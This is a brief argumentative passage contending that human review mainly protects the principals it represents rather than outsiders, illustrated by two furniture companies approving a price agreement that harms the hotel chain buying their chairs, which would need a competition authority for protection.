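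Human review protects outsiders much less than it protects principals, because the reviewer represents the principal. Two furniture companies that profit from a price agreement would both approve it, so the hotel chain buying their chairs would still need a competition authority to protect it.
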